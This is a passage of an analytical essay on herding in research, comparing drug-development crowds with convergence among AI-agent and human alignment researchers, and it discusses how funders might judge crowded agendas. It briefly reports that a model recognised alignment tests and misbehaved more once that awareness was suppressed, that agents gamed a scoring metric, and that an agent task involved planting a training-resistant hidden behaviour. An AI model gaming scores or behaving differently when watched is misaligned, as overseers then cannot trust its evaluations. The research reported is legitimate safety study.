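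Earlier experiments reviewed by Agranov and colleagues suggest that people may copy too little or too much. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many cascade experiments found that people follow their own private information more often than is good for them. In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, participants decided in waves of four. Each wave's choices partly repeated those of the wave before, so participants should have discounted them and sometimes even chosen the opposite. They rarely did, and would have made better decisions by ignoring each other. Drug companies also tend to enter in waves, so a company that counts the latest ten entrants as ten new pieces of evidence may be making the same mistake.

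### Why records of who invested are not enough

Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish "intentional" herding, in which investors set out to copy others, from "spurious" herding, in which people with similar information and problems make similar choices. If interest rates rise and many investors sell shares, they may all be reacting to the same news. An investor herds intentionally only if learning what others have done changes their decision.

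This definition depends on what the investor would have done otherwise, and a list of investments doesn't show that. Suppose two companies start a TIGIT programme in the same month of 2021. One had read Roche's trial and would have gone ahead without any interest from rivals. The other had doubts about the trial but went ahead because Merck had entered. Their entries in a database of drugs in development would look identical. Researchers can try to control for public news and check whether choices still cluster, but Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that any remaining pattern could come from a cascade, concern for reputation or the way managers are paid.

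They also describe spurious herding as efficient, which is often reasonable for investors in shares but too generous for research. An investor who buys the same share as another does not duplicate the other's work, but fifteen companies that respond separately to the same trial may all run nearly the same experiment, and the fifteenth may add very little even though its managers copied nobody.

To identify copying, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw what others did, which they can ask in a laboratory experiment. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices. This let them distinguish between people who would have followed the crowd regardless of their private information and people who made the same choice as everyone else but could still have changed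 their minds.

*Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) presents a way to estimate herding from ordinary trading records. In the model, news changes a company's value on some days, and some traders then receive private but imperfect information about whether the news is good or bad. These traders know there is news, but the dealer who sets the price does not, so the dealer raises it too slowly after a run of purchases. A trader with unfavourable information may then conclude that the earlier buyers had favourable information, judge the share underpriced and buy it.

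Cipriani and Guarino then fitted the model to the sequence of trades in one American company, Ashland, during 1995. They estimated that the private information was wrong 40% of the time. On days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. Herding was heavier on some days. On average, it moved the price away from where it would otherwise have been by 4% of the share's expected value.

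These estimates depend on the quality of the model, and the method needs a lot of data. Investors trade a share many times a day, whereas a drug target may attract a few dozen companies over several years. For drugs, it would be more practical to ask scientists what they believe. A company could have its scientists write down the odds that a target is right before they learn which rivals are working on it, and again afterwards. The difference between the two answers would show how much the rivals' choices had influenced them, though outsiders would seldom see the answers.

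### Six tests of a crowd

An outsider who cannot see what companies believed has to rely on indirect signs, and six are worth checking. Some help to detect copying, while others show whether a crowd is useful, regardless of why it formed.

The first test is whether independent lines of evidence supported the target before many teams began pursuing it. Separate teams using different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement raises v, the chance that the target is right, much more than repeated results from one team would.

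Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this idea on 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with a large set of automated experiments and counted it as replicated if the effect went in the same direction. About half would have replicated by chance. Among claims for which the automated experiments gave consistent results, those from a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance, while strongly supported claims, which averaged about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often than chance.

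Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared authors and 88.9% when they did not. That extra agreement did not make the claims more reliable. When a few authors dominated the work on a claim with many supporting papers, it was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors as for those whose papers shared the most, and the difference between the most and least varied methods was about as large. These are correlations, and a drug's effect on a gene in cultured cells does not establish a benefit to patients, but the study is large and its measure of success did not depend on the scientists who had made the claims.

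Independent teams can still share a flaw, as Sankyo and Beecham did when both tested compactin in rats. A simulation study, *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, finds that repeated confirmation does not guarantee that scientists converge on the truth. Anyone applying this test should therefore check whether the teams also used different methods.

It also helps to ask whether each entrant would have started without the others, because herding means it would not have. Patents and laboratory records may show that a company began work before its rivals announced anything. Such dates show that most makers of follow-on drugs were not simply waiting to copy an approved one. But a company may start a small project on its own and then run an expensive phase 3 trial because its rivals are running one. Companies that would each have started without the others may also have relied on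 the same weak trial.

Several teams pursuing the same target are more valuable when their attempts differ, whatever led them to it, because near copies tend to succeed or fail together. Outsiders can check for differences early, since patents and trial registries describe the molecules and the patients, but it is hard to know which differences matter. Arcus, for example, disabled the stem of its TIGIT antibody, a real change with a sound rationale, and the drug still failed. Variety doesn't affect whether the target is right, but if it is, variety raises the chance that at least one team makes a good drug.

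If later entrants do better than earlier ones, the companies working on the same target are together producing something that a single company might not have, which also suggests that teams are learning from each other. Companies can look for early signs of improvement, such as a longer half-life or a larger fall in LDL, before trials compare the drugs directly. This test is better at detecting success than predicting it, because a right target may take years to pass, although a wrong one never will.

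How companies respond to bad news gives some indication of why they entered. Companies that entered on the evidence should reconsider when it worsens, while companies that copied others in a cascade should leave readily because they had little evidence of their own. But managers who are worried about their reputations may stay. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive to avoid looking incompetent. When a public shock forces some projects to close through no fault of their managers, many other managers close theirs at the same time, because giving up then attracts less blame.

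Slow exits are a warning sign of copying, but a sudden mass exit may mean either that everyone has learned something or that managers were waiting for others to leave first so they wouldn't be blamed. Leaving can also be a mistake, as it may have been when Sankyo abandoned compactin.

The last test is to consider what else the marginal team's people and money could have done. This test comes closest to what a funder needs to know, though it does not detect copying. The marginal-team formula can be used to compare the options, but its inputs are often guesses. It is also hard to know where the money would have gone, since a company that drops an obesity drug may spend the savings on share buybacks instead of a neglected disease.

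### What the tests would have shown at the time

A fair trial of the tests uses only what people could have known when each crowd was forming, because knowing the outcome can make the early evidence seem clearer than it was. The approximate cutoff dates are 1984 for the statins, when a trial of cholestyramine drew companies back to cholesterol drugs; 2021 for GLP-1, when regulators approved semaglutide for obesity; the end of 2014 for PD-1; and the end of 2021 for TIGIT.

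| Test | Statins, 1984 | GLP-1, 2021 | PD-1, 2014 | TIGIT, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Strong that lowering LDL helps the heart, weak on long-term safety | Strong: several approved drugs from different companies | Strong: tumours shrank with two kinds of antibody, and patients lived longer in phase 3 | Weak: the main mouse study and the best trial both came from Roche |
| Would have come alone | Some would: Beecham found compactin independently | Probably, given the evidence and the market | Probably, given the evidence | Unclear: all had seen the same trial |
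| Real differences | Small: lovastatin and compactin differ by four atoms | Large: injections, pills and drugs with a second target | Small between the antibodies | Some: active or disabled stems |
| Later entrants better | Too early | Yes: semaglutide beat dulaglutide | Too early | Too early |
| Exit after bad news | Mixed: Sankyo left, Merck paused | Little bad news, though GlaxoSmithKline withdrew a drug with poor sales | No major bad news yet | No phase 3 result yet |
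| What the next team displaces | Room for several teams, with no statin on sale | Near copies would add little, new designs more | Two drugs approved, so later teams needed new uses or designs | Three to six teams worthwhile by a rough estimate, 15 in trials |

The clearest difference between TIGIT and the other three is how independent the evidence was, and anyone could have checked this in time. Many companies and reviewers found Roche's evidence convincing, but that did not make it more independent. It would have been more useful to ask where the evidence came from than how persuasive experts found it.

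For statins, the independent evidence covered the benefits of lowering LDL but not the drugs' long-term safety. The case for a target can depend on several claims, and the evidence for each needs checking separately.

Passing this test also doesn't guarantee success. Genetic evidence is often independent of the companies that use it, yet most programmes with genetic support still fail. The test is more useful for deciding how many teams to back at first than for predicting which programmes will succeed.

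Estimating what the next team displaces would also have worked in time for TIGIT. The guesses behind the figure of three to six teams could be well off, and 15 would still have been too many. For PD-1, the same kind of estimate would have misled a funder who never revised it, because the first successes created new reasons to enter. Funders need to repeat the estimate whenever v or the list of unmet needs changes.

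Differences between the attempts were visible early, but ranking the crowds by them would have worked badly, because the TIGIT drugs varied more than the first statins or the PD-1 antibodies. Variety is a good reason to prefer one applicant over another in the same crowd, but it is a poor way to judge the target they share.

Nobody outside the companies could have established which of them would have pursued TIGIT if the others had not. Even a confident answer would have been of limited use, because the risk came from all of them relying on the same small trial, whether or not any had copied another.

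Whether later entrants improved on earlier drugs and whether companies left after bad news became clear too late to guide decisions about the first wave. GLP-1 was the exception, because several generations of drugs had reached the market before the crowd grew to its present size. These signs are more useful for deciding whether to continue, and both would have counted against the phase 3 trials that AstraZeneca added to its TIGIT programme in 2025.

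## Convergence in alignment research: what has been observed

Most of these tests rely on evidence that medicine produces routinely, such as trial results and death counts. Alignment research produces much less evidence of this kind. One advantage it has is that researchers can have a team of AI agents work on a problem, watch whether their ideas converge, and then repeat the experiment.

### How the evidence differs from medicine's

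Alignment researchers have no agreed endpoint, whereas medicine has outcomes that nearly everyone accepts. The 4S trial counted deaths, and even people who doubted statins had to accept the count. Alignment researchers want a system that behaves well in situations nobody has tried, including ones where bad behaviour would be rare but disastrous. In practice they measure substitutes, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, much as statin researchers measured LDL before 4S. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models.

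A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a tumour in a drug trial cannot do. When the AI company Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed that awareness inside the model, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Alignment research also has no deciding trial like phase 3, which tests a drug in the kind of patient who will later take it. The systems that most worry alignment researchers are more capable than any that exist, so nobody can test a method on them yet. Researchers instead build smaller problems with a similar structure. Success on one of these raises v, the chance that the hypothesis is right, only to the extent that the smaller problem resembles the real one.

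The models that alignment researchers study also keep changing. Developers replace them every few months, and a result from one model may not hold for the next. Statins, by contrast, acted on the same enzyme in 1978 and in 1994, so evidence from different decades added up. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that approaches based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on the small models it used. The researchers expect that such approaches might work on more capable models. The failure may reflect the models tested rather than the approach, much as compactin, an early statin, failed to lower cholesterol in rats but lowered it in people.

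Experiments on convergence among AI agents are fast and cheap. An AI company can come close to rerunning an episode of convergence with its agents unable to see one another's work, which a drug company cannot do with the companies that pursued TIGIT.

### Nine agents with directions and nine without

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both teams worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model represents people who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the weak and strong models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model had half a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, and the strong model had four billion.

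The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best score were 80%, a student that reached 65% would have a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the best score.

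Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran experiments, and posted findings and code to its team's shared forum. In one team, the researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using tools for inspecting the inside of a model or giving some training examples more weight. The other team received no directions.

To measure how varied the ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training, data filtering or combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over the families, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. It is zero when every agent works in the same family and rises as they spread out:

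| How nine agents divide | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 |
| Five in one family, four in another | 0.99 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 |

The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept its methods varied, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. Its best method reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of agents' work costing about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions still achieved almost three times that figure, so its PGR was somewhere below 0.7.

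The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people, because the researchers tuned published methods while the agents could invent new ones. Some agents also gamed the score instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

The experiment provides suggestive but limited evidence about convergence. It covered one problem with one team in each condition, so it cannot show how much two identically treated teams would have differed. The assigned directions may also have helped because they were good suggestions, not because they differed from one another. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare several teams that received varied suggestions with several teams whose members all received the same one.

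### The winning methods on other problems

The agents' best method also worked on other data. It scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, where the human-tuned methods scored about half as much. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's own training system. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 seems not to have been tested at that scale.

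A drug can likewise pass phase 2 and fail phase 3, as tiragolumab did in lung cancer. In both cases researchers chose a candidate because it did well in a small test, and some of such a candidate's lead usually comes from luck or from a close fit to that test. But tiragolumab's failure was stronger evidence than the failure on Sonnet 4, because Roche gave the intended drug to the intended patients and followed them for years. Wen and colleagues tried one idea in one simple form, and suspect they did not draw out the larger model's preferences properly. They could also repeat the attempt at a small fraction of the cost of a phase 3 trial. Until somebody does, the 0.97 is good evidence that agents can search quickly, but weak evidence that they found a method developers can use.

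### A larger follow-up

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a broader study of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into a harmful answer). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that improved several benchmarks at once. The agents first received a shared survey of the published research and could see each other's results throughout.

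The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a single approach dominated the proposals for nearly every failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers over others. But on two of the ten failures, the agents switched together to a different approach about halfway through, once it was scoring better, as agents that share evidence should.

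This convergence did no obvious harm. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than the attempt on Sonnet 4, but it does not test transfer, because the agents searched on the large model itself and optimised the same audit that produced the score.

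Chen and colleagues also ran almost exactly the comparison that the April study lacked. They tested three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, running each kind seven times. Some teams received no human idea, some received one idea from experienced safety researchers that all five agents shared, and some received five such ideas, a different one for each agent. Teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could explain.

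Seven runs of each kind make this better evidence than the April comparison, but the two studies tested somewhat different things. The August agents started from detailed proposals and could abandon them after a fair try, whereas the April agents started from vague directions and stayed spread out. The problems also differed. The jailbreak literature already contained methods that worked, so agents lost little by converging on it. The published methods that the researchers tuned for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Variety may plausibly matter more when the obvious approach is poor, but neither study tested this.

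The August agents may also have missed better methods by converging. In two further runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, the researchers accepted a proposal only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did better than the ordinary ones on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. In a separate audit of simulated conversations, they did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. With only one such run for each failure, the results show only that the most popular method was not always the best available.

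A shared measure can mislead a group more than a shared method does. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks and scored each team on a single benchmark, different for each team. Every team raised its own score, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect result. On benchmarks the team had not seen, its winning method had an average effect close to zero. Adding agents to such a team would have produced more methods that failed on other benchmarks.

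### The same ideas without contact

Agents that share a forum may copy each other, so convergence within a team does not show why it happened. Comparing separate runs is more informative. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* (Arcadia Impact, 2026) describes tasks on which four to six Claude agents worked for many hours, and fresh runs of two of those tasks. In one task, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. They found that the scoring test was too easy and invented harder ones. In a second run with one fewer agent, the agents reached the same conclusion about the test and tried strategies equivalent to those in the first run.

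On another task, the agents had to write an essay arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers. Without anyone suggesting the idea, two runs with different Claude models each examined the same piece of testing software, calculated how much of its code Claude had written, and used that figure as their main evidence.

These are only a few case studies, but they show that agents can converge without copying. Versions of one model were trained on much the same material, so they tend to produce the same ideas, as companies may after reading the same trial. If ten separate runs agree, a funder should count them as much less than ten independent opinions. Using a different developer's model for some of the runs might help, though other models were trained on much of the same literature, which human researchers read too. On deception, Chen and colleagues found that the best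 human proposal and the best agent method shared the core idea of training a model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

### Sparse autoencoders: how the crowd formed

Human researchers converged on the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a method for finding readable features inside a language model. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. An SAE learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a pattern across the whole list, and rebuilds the list from just a few of them. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

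reconstruction error + λ × penalty for using many features

A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features but usually makes its reconstruction less accurate. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could name. They might then spot a model planning to deceive, even if they had not known in advance what to look for.

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge constantly. This showed that amplifying a feature could change a model's behavior, but not that SAEs were better than simpler tools for any practical purpose.

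Many groups took up work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. The wider field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how models compute their answers, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

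Social influence may explain some of that growth. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga credits much of the method's popularity to the enthusiasm of Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team and mentored many newcomers. But the early results were public and exciting, so newcomers could also have chosen SAEs after reading them, and one blogger's recollection is not enough to separate the two explanations.

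Much of the work in this period was aimed at making SAE reconstructions more accurate with fewer features. Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity are surrogate measures. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so better scores on these measures do not establish that the features are right or useful for anything else.

### The negative results of 2025

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAE features and a linear probe detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks not seen in training. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector built on one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One built on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but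 clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features as classifiers on many datasets. The features sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues had found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in their data, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could do that about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare against. The researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

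The two negative results are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other researchers on removing knowledge from a model and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations). The steering result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply entitled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

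None of this settled whether the hypothesis was wrong or the tools were poor. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case no SAE would find one. Or the concept may be there and current SAEs may be bad at learning it. In the terms used for drugs, the first would be a problem with v and the second a problem with q. Smith and colleagues also found that probes did worse on an SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding information that mattered. That counts against current SAEs more than against the idea of readable features.

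### Who left and who stayed

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. By their account, their own test would not have been enough evidence to change course, but repeated failures on different tasks and a shortage of convincing successes persuaded them. The team later set out a new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends trying the simplest methods first and checking progress on tasks with measurable results. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", but still wanted a portfolio of methods.

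Others may have left SAE research on weaker grounds. Agarriga describes people saying that SAEs don't work and that it would be better to study something else. If those people were repeating Google DeepMind's conclusion without weighing its evidence, the exit was also partly a cascade. Agarriga also reports that a group led by Lee Sharkey moved to a different method because it had come to doubt the theory of concepts behind SAEs. Google DeepMind did not leave altogether. In January 2026 Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the team's earlier public collection of SAEs.

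Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. Anthropic's researchers look for active features in a worrying conversation, then use those features to monitor other conversations. One practical problem they describe is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. A new version averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking that turn out from nine others (74% against 95%). Anthropic helped to invent SAEs and has a stake in them, but it also uses them on its own models, which gives it a reason to notice if they are useless.

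### The defenders' reply and the position in 2026

Agarriga calls the change of mood about SAEs an overcorrection. Linear probes need labelled examples, so they can find only what somebody has already thought to look for. SAEs don't need labels, so testing how well they detect known concepts may miss their main use. Agarriga also argues that many features are readable and that better designs may fix current faults, but admits that SAEs had not helped in the author's own research. Smith and colleagues partly agreed. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures, and found it hard to tell which flaws were permanent.

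The argument about discovery is the stronger part of the reply, but it needs evidence that SAEs reveal things simpler methods would miss. The hope for better designs is harder to test, because almost any failure can be blamed on the current version.

Later studies have made the doubts about SAEs more specific. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The share recovered depends on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which one kind of SAE recovered 98% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, and 23% when it could use 50. Other researchers found that some standard scores for how interpretable features are were about as high for models with random, untrained parameters as for trained models. Agarriga blames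 the automated scoring, but if that is right, high scores were also poor evidence for SAEs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that studies often disagree because they test different claims. A feature can help control a model without revealing how the model normally works, while a readable feature may be useless for control. Results also depend on what SAEs are compared with. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple adjustment to the activations scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one scored 42.3, though the researchers also intervened at different places in the model. By October 2026, SAEs had a plausible role in exploration, but the evidence did not support treating them as the best general tool for reading or controlling models.

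The groups that took up SAEs after the first results had a reasonable case, since the idea was new and the possible benefit was large. The field's long reliance on surrogate measures is harder to defend. Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and compared them with a method already in common use. Once good public SAEs existed, another group could have run a similar test in 2024, while many researchers were still competing to improve reconstruction.

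## How an alignment funder could judge a crowded agenda

Well before 2025, a funder could have commissioned the comparison that Smith and colleagues ran on SAEs. It would have had to notice that the agenda was crowded, ask why, and estimate what one more research group would add.

### Who pays for the research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for donating to AI safety projects, covers thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026.

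| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
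| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders together | $17 million | $53 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another, and because the 2026 figures are partly plans and guesses. The OpenAI Foundation would rank second but has not published a list of its AI grants. The table covers AI safety as a whole, including policy and training, and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment research.

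In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports that commitments for technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million. One recent grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is slightly more than the table records for the other twelve funders combined in all of 2025.

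Those twelve are also less separate than they look, which matters because having several funders protects a good idea from one funder's mistake only if they judge it separately. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He and that fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, are both donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs one of the smaller funds and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

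In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes that some good research groups have funding gaps because they want a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.

### When the funder causes the convergence

A funder this large may have created the crowd it is judging. The recruitment post describes three sources of grants. Some begin as applications, often with "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". Some are renewals, which focus on expanding the groups that have done best. Others start with the funder, which identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps set up the project. All three can pull researchers towards the funder's view of the field.

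Calls for proposals do this openly. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists a 2025 call from Coefficient Giving that offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Universities pass such calls on to their researchers. Ohio State tells its staff in *Event Recap* that Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, will pay $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models.

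If forty groups then propose work on deception, the funder learns that they want the money, but very little about whether the approach will work. Even if no group copied another, all forty could be responding to the same call, much as drug companies responded to Roche's TIGIT trial.

Steering can still be worthwhile, because a central funder can consider what each group adds and so divide groups among agendas better than competition would, like the planner in Kitcher's example. The funder may also know things about its grantees that nobody else does. But a funder that steers groups towards an agenda would be wrong to later treat their number as independent evidence for it.

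A funder can check its influence on crowding by looking at what applicants worked on before the call and asking what they would do with the same money and no conditions. It can also spend part of its budget on a call with no set topic. If few of those applicants choose the popular agenda, the funder's own calls probably explain much of the crowding.

### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the best public estimates of how many people work on each agenda. It sorts papers and posts from the year up to November 2025 into about 70 agendas and, for most of them, gives a guess at the number of full-time staff.

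| Agenda | Main idea | Full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | Break activations into readable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | Get safe work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 | 4 |
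| Scientist AI | Build AI that predicts but does not pursue goals | 1–10 | 2 |

More than 500 people work on the largest category, iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by training on their outputs. Most of them work at AI companies, so a foundation that looked only at its own grantees would miss most of them.

These numbers are good for little more than ranking agendas whose ranges lie far apart. Arb Research says it spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and allowed the same people to appear under several agendas. Two of its interpretability categories have identical lists of names and identical estimates of 30–60 staff. A researcher whose work appears in the review commented that three of the titles listed for that work seemed to have been made up by a language model, although the links led to real papers. Arb Research has since corrected the titles.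 Coefficient Giving, which provides most of the field's money, also paid for the review, which is the main overview of the field.

The estimates are also a year old, and funding has grown quickly since. They leave out AI agents, which can now do some of the same work.

The ranges are wide enough to change a decision. If a group has five to ten people, the 50–100 people in sparse coding could make up between five and 20 groups. With v at 0.5 and q at 0.15, the fifth group on an agenda adds 0.039 to the chance of success, and the twentieth adds 0.003.

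Estimates of money per agenda are worse. Arb Research does not compile funding figures. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 4,900 grants, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Large grants often support a whole organisation, which may pursue several agendas. A funder could get much better figures for its own spending by recording the agenda, or the split between agendas, when it approves each grant.

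### What a funder could collect

A funder can learn little from headcounts about v for an agenda's hypothesis or q for one group's method. It can ask each applicant privately for both numbers before they see each other's views. It should also ask about agendas they do not work on, because people tend to overrate the one they have chosen and applicants have a reason to sound confident. If it asks again after they have seen the other answers, any changes will indicate how much they rely on each other.

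Some of the forecasts should concern results due within a year, so that the funder can score them. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to a result that never arrived would score 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% would score 0.25. Over many forecasts, people score best by reporting what they really believe.

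*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where reviewers publish their opinions on AI safety projects and build a track record. This makes reviewers accountable, but later reviewers of a project can defer to earlier ones. Keeping opinions sealed until all reviewers have submitted theirs would avoid this problem and still leave a public record.

Each group should also say, before it is funded, which result would make it stop and by when. If several groups name the same experiment, the funder has probably found a test worth paying for. Each group should distinguish a result that would discredit the hypothesis from one that would discredit only its own method. A group working on a very new idea may not be able to answer precisely, but one that has worked on an agenda for years and still cannot name such a result is asking for support regardless of the evidence.

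For the most important results, the funder can pay a second group to try to replicate them using different methods. Suppose v is 0.5, and a replication succeeds 80% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Success raises v to 0.8, and failure lowers it to 0.2. A replication that shared the first group's flaws could leave v at 0.5. AI agents could make replication cheap, though they should preferably use models from more than one developer.

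Groups should also show results on tasks they did not choose. An outsider can set the tasks and keep them secret until the method is final. This would expose gains limited to one benchmark, like those of Chen and colleagues' jailbreak teams. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences is running an interpretability contest between a red team and a blue team. In this format, one side can set problems for the other.

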